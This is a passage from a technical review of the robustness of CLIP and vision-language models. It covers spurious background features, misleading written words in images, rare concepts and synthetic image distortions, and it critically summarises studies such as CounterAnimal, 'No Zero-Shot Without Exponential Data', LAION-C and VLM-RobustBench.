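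Agarwal and colleagues also built their own set, COVAR, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. ViT-B/16's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Unnatural editing may explain part of the drop. Backgrounds still clearly affect CLIP's answers, though less than CounterAnimal's headline figure of 30 points suggests.

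### Larger models, more data and cleaner data

Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models to see what reduces the drop on CounterAnimal.

- **Larger models.** With LAION's 2 billion pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the largest encoder, ViT-bigG/14.
- **More data.** Going from LAION-400M to LAION's 2 billion pairs reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Even this small gain may be inflated, because a model trained on LAION-400M had chosen the photographs.
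- **Cleaner data.** Models trained on DataComp's filtered pairs had drops of 16.1 points for ViT-B/16 and 9.4 for ViT-L/14. With DFN's filtered data, the drops were 14.4 and 10.2.

The team also reports that these conclusions hold for effective robustness. But much of the benefit from cleaner data seems to come from better accuracy on every background. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN's data scores 85.0% on easy backgrounds and 70.6% on hard ones. A much larger model trained on LAION's unfiltered 2 billion pairs scores 85.7% and 73.1%, so the cleaner data give no advantage on hard backgrounds when accuracy on easy ones is about the same. DFN's gain may also come from its filter, which tends to select images like ImageNet's, because all the animals are ImageNet classes.

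A newer and larger study found partly conflicting results. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, on two tasks with known misleading cues. In CelebA, a model has to tell whether a celebrity has blonde hair, a trait correlated with gender. In UrbanCars, it has to tell city cars from country cars in composite images, where the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong answer.

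The study divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of the right answer and the cues, and scores a model by its worst group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

It then ranks the models by size, by amount of training data and by accuracy, and correlates these rankings.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
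|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The models in these correlations differ in many ways. In 26 comparisons where only encoder size varied, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, it did better 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This suggests that a larger encoder stops helping when two misleading cues occur together, but it is little evidence that size does harm.

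Sarridis and colleagues agree with Wang's team that cleaner data help. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on a less filtered web collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to "curation alone", but that claim is too strong because the two averages cover different kinds of model.

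Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons other than spurious features. Suppose a model labels too many cars "country" and gets 60% of city cars and 95% of country cars right on every background. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, although the background has no effect. This may explain part of the large spread between models. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups, and the lower score is worse than random guessing.

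### Whether the contrastive loss protects against backgrounds

Xue and colleagues had proved that detailed captions can make contrastive training more robust than label training. Wang and colleagues use the same simplified linear version of CLIP but allow the background to be more prominent than the animal. If μ is its prominence, the score for class y′ is approximately

score(y′) ≈ y′ · [(1 + σ²) · z_animal + (2μp − 1) · z_background]

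The other symbols are as before, with σ² for the variation among animals of one class and p for the share of training images whose background matches. When p is close to 1, a typical cow on sand has a score for "cow" of about

σ² + 2 − 2μ

With σ² = 1 and μ = 1, this is 1, and CLIP recognises the cow on sand, as in the earlier example. With μ = 2 it is −1, and CLIP gives the wrong answer. In general, CLIP fails on at least about half of the mismatched images once μ reaches (σ² + 2)/2. If the backgrounds hardly vary, then at μ = 2 CLIP gets at least 69% of the mismatched images wrong and at least 99% of the matched ones right.

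The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the prominence of the background. But the new proof does not cover training with labels, so it cannot establish by itself that the contrastive loss offers no extra protection. The team relies on experiments to show that. In one, they fine-tuned OpenAI models on nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour in about 80% of its images, and then tested the models with the colours switched.

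| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| Contrastive, captions name the object | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Contrastive, captions name the object and colour | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Labels | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Every kind of fine-tuning on these images removed most of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss gives no meaningful robustness, although ViT-B/16 kept 21.0% with one kind of caption. Naming the colour in the captions did not help, which suggests that more detailed captions may not be enough. In another test with coloured digits and perfect captions, contrastive and label training gave similar results. CLIP without fine-tuning lost less than 2 points when the colours changed, because it had never learned the link between object and colour.

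### Pose, texture and other visual factors

CounterAnimal tests only backgrounds. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 ImageNet classifiers on ten visual factors. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test images for features such as an unusual pose or colour. For each factor, they fitted a trend between accuracy on the affected images and accuracy on all images, and looked for models above or below it.

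CLIP did better than the trend on six factors: colour, shape, texture, unusually small objects, unusually large objects and subcategory. It did worse than the trend on pose and on objects only partly in view. On background, it followed the same trend as the other models. The images in this test were not selected based on any model's errors, so the test is better suited than CounterAnimal to comparing the two families, though the images come from ImageNet.

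CLIP models trained on LAION did better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's data, but worse on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, so more data from the same source did not change which factors caused difficulty.

Tu and colleagues also used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Critics had worried that earlier networks relied on texture. CLIP models classified these pictures by shape more often than the other groups of models did, but fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this tendency. Larger models did not always rely more on shape. When both were trained on 80 million LAION pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 relied on shape less than ViT-B/32. Tu and colleagues suspect that training models to match images with text causes the preference for shape, but they did not test this.

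### Written words in the image

CLIP's training also gave it a weakness that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are unlikely to develop. Web pictures often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as "teapot" printed across a shop's photo of a teapot. Reading these words helps CLIP match pictures to captions, so the contrastive loss probably rewards it. But the word "teapot" is a spurious feature when someone sticks it on another object.

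Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects, and CLIP named what was written on the label instead of the object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits them with first describing this problem. In *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021), CLIP took a picture of a Model T car for a mountain bike or an oxcart when those words were written on it in large enough letters. A smaller "bike" reduced CLIP's confidence but did not change its answer. Writing does not always mislead CLIP, which recognised a garden spider with 81% confidence despite writing in the picture.

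The weakness persists in later models. According to *Not What You Asked For*, the SCAM benchmark tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with misleading handwritten words and found an average drop in accuracy of 26%. *Dyslexify* (2025) looked for the cause inside the encoder by adding the name of a wrong class to each image and fitting linear probes to the encoder's features. At the last layer, a probe could identify the added word with more than 99% accuracy in every OpenCLIP model tested, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, so a larger encoder does not filter out the word. The probes show only that the information is present, not that every model follows the word when it classifies the image.

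*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP's errors with those of linear classifiers. CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues, but did much worse when images contained written words or when class names were ambiguous, like "crane". Larger CLIP models did better overall, and more detailed prompts helped, particularly with written words.

### Models that combine CLIP with a language model

Many later systems connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), such systems should inherit CLIP's vulnerability to written words in images. They are also sensitive to backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested two of them, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per animal. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, and MiniGPT-4's from 48.0% to 39.7%. These drops are smaller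 in percentage points than those of most CLIP models. Relative to its starting accuracy, however, LLaVA lost a quarter, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost a sixth in the same setup.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 newer models on 124 kinds of spurious feature, with one real and ten synthetic questions for each. The best model answered only 37.1% correctly. However, the benchmark was built from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so the low scores have the same selection problem as CounterAnimal. The paper used edited images to check that a spurious feature had caused each error, which makes the examples more convincing than the average score. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of spurious feature absent from the fine-tuning data.

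## Images that are rare on the web

Most of the tests so far use kinds of pictures that are common on the web, even where researchers removed those kinds from the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes a test on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Such images were rare in CLIP's training data. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the MNIST images correctly, which was worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a method that only multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results.

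CLIP did well at reading digitally rendered sentences, a kind of image that is common on the web. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near copies of MNIST's handwritten digits and for images with similar content, and found almost nothing that resembled them. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" in deep learning. In their view, CLIP gets around the problem by training on so much varied data that most test images resemble something in it. They call it naive to assume that this will work for every image.

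Logistic regression beat CLIP on MNIST after training on MNIST's own labelled digits, so its success shows that the digits are easy to tell apart, not that it copes better with unfamiliar images. CLIP's 88% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Nobody in the study added handwritten digits to CLIP's training data to see whether accuracy rose. But the explanation that CLIP had seen too few of them fits later experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained only photographs.

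### Specialist tasks and learning from one example

CLIP was also much worse than specialised systems at distinguishing car models, flower species and aircraft variants, and it struggled to count the objects in a picture. Its accuracy could be close to random guessing when it judged the distance to the nearest car in a photo. Across the datasets that come with labelled training images, zero-shot CLIP was on average about as good as a linear classifier on a ResNet-50's features, which is well below the best results on most of them. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much training compute to match the best results, which was not feasible in 2021.

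Some of these failures occur because captions rarely contain the relevant information, even when the images are common. The web has plenty of street photographs, but few captions give the distance to the nearest car. CLIP learns whatever helps it match images with captions, so it can recognize a kind of image well and still fail at a task that captions rarely cover. Traffic signs, satellite photographs and medical scans may have both problems, since few people post them and fewer still describe them in specialist terms. For satellite and wildlife-camera images, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on labelled examples before testing it, so their results provide little evidence of what it had learned from the web.

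People need far fewer examples. In one experiment, Radford and colleagues asked people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs.

| | Accuracy on pet breeds |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 93.5% |
| People with no example photos | 53.7% |
| People with one example per breed | 75.7% |
| People with two examples per breed | 75.7% |

CLIP was far more accurate than people, but a single example per breed raised human accuracy by 22 points. Nearly all of this gain came on pictures that people had been unsure about, so they seem to have known when they couldn't identify the breed. CLIP gains much less from a few examples. On ImageNet, a linear probe on its features needs 16 labelled images per class to match the zero-shot classifier. CLIP's original training also processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which would take a person 405 years to view at one image per second.

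### How often a concept appears in the training data

If CLIP needs many examples of each concept, it should do worst on things web users rarely photograph or mention. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* with 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets. For classification, a concept is a class name such as "goldfish". For other tasks, it is a noun from the test captions or prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat".

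They counted each concept in three steps:

1. **Captions.** They reduced the words in every caption to their basic forms and built an index of which captions contain which words. For a concept of several words, they counted the captions that contain all of them.
2. **Images.** They ran a tagging model, RAM++, over the training images to find the ones that show the concept. A language model had written the descriptions that RAM++ used.
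3. **Both.** They kept the pairs in which the caption mentions the concept and the image shows it, and took their number as the concept's frequency.

The third step matters because captions often don't describe their images. In 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M, the image and the text shared none of the concepts, compared with 5% in LAION-400M. Santurkar and colleagues likewise found that Flickr users tend not to describe what their photographs show.

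Udandarao and colleagues then compared frequency with accuracy for ten CLIP models trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here b is the number of points gained each time the frequency grows tenfold. With the invented values a = −5 and b = 15, the formula gives the following results.

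| Training pairs with the concept | Predicted accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the next 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

The model needs 9,000 more pairs with this concept to go from 40% to 55%, and another 90,000 to gain the next 15 points. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean by "exponential data". Collecting a larger dataset from the same sources would not close the gap between rare and common concepts. If the dataset grew tenfold and the same line still held, accuracy would rise by 15 points on every concept, so the model would still be 30 points less accurate on a concept with a hundredth as many examples as another. The line cannot continue forever, since it would reach 100% at 10 million pairs. In some of the real plots, accuracy already dips slightly for the most common concepts.

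The pattern held for different prompts and image encoders, and for two variants of CLIP's training method, CyCLIP and SLIP. Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more images that closely resemble the test images. They used the similarity pruning of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to remove the 50 million images most similar to the test images from LAION-200M. Accuracy fell substantially, but its relation with concept frequency remained. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

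Neither test shows that frequency alone causes the difference. Many of the rarest concepts are species of bird or variants of aircraft, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model is trained on. A better test would be to add examples of a few rare concepts, retrain the model and check whether accuracy on those concepts follows the line. The plots average over concepts with similar frequencies, which hides how much individual concepts differ. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the average accuracy of many rare concepts than the accuracy of one.

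### A test of rare objects

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in all the datasets. The correlation between concept frequencies in pairs of datasets ranged from 0.63, for the smallest and largest datasets, to 0.97. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of web source changes how robust a model is to sketches or odd viewpoints. For rare objects, switching to another source may help much less, because people on different websites photograph and write about similar things.

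Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. It has about 130,000 web images of things such as eggnog, worm snakes and tropical kingbirds, with labels checked by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Between them, the models were trained on ten datasets, including OpenAI's and Google's private ones.

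Larger models narrowed the gap. Among high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. This may only be movement along a steep trend line, as on ImageNetV2, where each extra point on ImageNet also comes with a gain of more than one point. Because the two tests have different classes, the gap between them partly reflects how hard those classes are to distinguish.

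Udandarao and colleagues conclude, as Pham and colleagues had, that "zero-shot" is a misleading name for CLIP's results. Their more important result is that a larger web crawl adds mostly more of what is already common, so it is an inefficient way to teach a model about rare subjects such as worm snakes. Deliberately collecting pictures of them should be more efficient, although this study did not try it.

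### Older tests with altered images

Synthetic shifts also produce unfamiliar images. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared six CLIP models with ImageNet networks on three synthetic test sets and a range of adversarial attacks. Across all these tests, CLIP averaged 11.8% below ImageNet networks with the same architecture.

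Much of this deficit may reflect CLIP's lower accuracy on unaltered images rather than weaker robustness. The ImageNet networks were 14 to 17 points more accurate than their CLIP counterparts on unaltered ImageNet images, so one would expect them to do better on altered ones too. Wang and colleagues note that CLIP's effective robustness was comparable and only its relative robustness was clearly lower.

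Some of the attacks give stronger evidence of a weakness in CLIP. In one, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and uses them to search for small harmful changes to the pixels. This attack cut the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 from about 84% to 75.5%, and that of a CLIP model with the same architecture from about 67% to 42.8%. CLIP lost about 24 points and the ImageNet model about 9, so CLIP's lower starting accuracy cannot explain the difference.

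### LAION-C: distortions that the web lacks

Ordinary distortions have a further problem as a test of CLIP. ImageNet-C, the best-known set of distorted images, adds effects such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M for these effects by name and easily found images that looked like those in the test. A model trained on LAION may handle blur well simply because it has seen many blurred pictures. They therefore designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web:

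- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitch** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- **Checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- **Shapes** covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches cut from other pictures.

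These shifts are all synthetic and deliberately strange. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic shifts is a poor guide to robustness on natural ones, but the advantage of these shifts is that a model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

Li and colleagues give two kinds of numerical evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new. First, LAION-C has a Fréchet inception distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. This measure compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. Second, models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The stickers, for example, cover about 66% of the object at the mildest setting and about 92% at the strongest.

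To find out how much information the distortions leave, the team fine-tuned a large network, first trained on LAION with CLIP's method, on about 336,000 distorted pictures. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Most of the pictures with vertical lines were therefore still recognisable, and the network had failed on them because it lacked practice with the distortion. Radford and colleagues had made a similar argument from MNIST, but here the researchers also trained the network on the missing kind of image. They warn that the fine-tuned network probably learned tricks specific to these distortions, so the result does not show how to make networks robust in general.

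### People and models on the same distorted images

The pictures come from ImageNet's test set and are grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and bottle, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, some trained only on ImageNet and others trained on much larger datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2024 that answer questions about images, on a smaller sample.

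For comparison, 19 students classified distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory, in 11,400 trials altogether. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised beforehand with other distortions and earned a bonus for high scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

| | EVA-G | EVA02-L | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | Best person | Average person |
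|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
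| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best people by a wide margin on checkerboards, shapes and stickers. The two are level on glitches, and people have a small lead on mosaics. The best model is slightly ahead overall on vertical lines, but people do better than every model at the strongest setting. ResNet-50, a standard network for much of the 2010s, is far below the average person on every distortion.

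A few details favour the models. People had only 2.5 seconds per picture, and each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" column combines the scores of different people. The models had also trained on ImageNet photographs, so their training covered the objects and the style of photography but not the distortions. These details would not explain a 40-point lead on shapes.

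Part of the models' lead may come from using the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, some water may still be visible, and a network can guess "boat" from the water. Li and colleagues think this is likely with the stickers. A model that guesses from backgrounds can score well on LAION-C and still fail on a boat in a car park, much as CLIP models do worse on animals in unusual places. EVA's training may also have contributed to the lead, since it involved filling in hidden parts of images.

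The mistakes also suggest that models and people work differently. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were both right or both wrong about the same picture, and corrected for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of pictures on which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose a model gets 70% of the pictures right and a person gets 50% right. They would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50%, of the pictures. If they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The measured values ranged from about 0 to 0.4, no higher than in earlier studies with older models, even though the best models have become more accurate than people on these images.

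Web-scale training does not guarantee an advantage on distortions that the web lacks. On LAION-C, which tests such distortions, a ViT-B/16 trained on the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%, while a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION with CLIP's method scored 36.4%, although both scored about 85% on ordinary ImageNet images. The two networks also differ in other ways, including how finely they divide the image, so training data may not explain the whole gap.

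### Newer models that answer questions about images

The commercial models in LAION-C date from 2024. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. All are open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the leading closed models. The benchmark changes the images in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. The models answer multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

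These changes are also synthetic, but most are far less unusual than LAION-C's. The table gives the average loss on MMBench for the nine models that answered without first reasoning step by step. They got about 88% of the questions right on unaltered images.

| Change to the image | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Strong upsampling | 30.7 |
| Strong elastic distortion, which bends the image like rubber | 25.3 |
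| Turning the image upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 |
| Mirroring the image | 6.9 |
| Removing the colour | 3.2 |

The models scored 46.7 points lower without an image than with the original one. Strong upsampling, which recomputes the image on a finer grid of pixels, lowered their scores by about two thirds as much, but heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than 1 point. Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect, but did not test, that the cause lies in the image encoders, which cut an image into small patches and may fail when the contents of a patch shift.

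Some of these losses probably overstate the models' weakness. The questions and answers stayed the same when the images changed, but mirroring a picture swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns a white car black. A model that correctly describes the altered picture would be marked wrong. With glass blur, the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting but only 4.1 at the strongest. The researchers take this as a sign that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty, but it may also mean that the blur settings are badly ordered.

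Rarity on the web can explain only some of the results. Upside-down photographs and inverted colours are uncommon there, and compressed images are very common, which fits the losses they caused. But enlarged pictures are also common on the web, and upsampling caused the largest loss.

Larger models lose barely less than smaller ones. On MMBench, the average loss over all 133 settings shrank by 0.4 to 1.4 points for each tenfold increase in size, depending on the family. On MMMU-Pro, it shrank in two families and grew by about 3 points in Qwen's. Each trend is based on only two or three models, and MMBench supplied only 869 questions, so small differences mean little. Larger models did no better under the worst change, strong upsampling, where the 4-billion-weight Qwen model lost 26.3 points and the 30-billion-weight one lost 29.4. Two Qwen models that reason step by step before answering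 lost 29.5 and 30.8 points.
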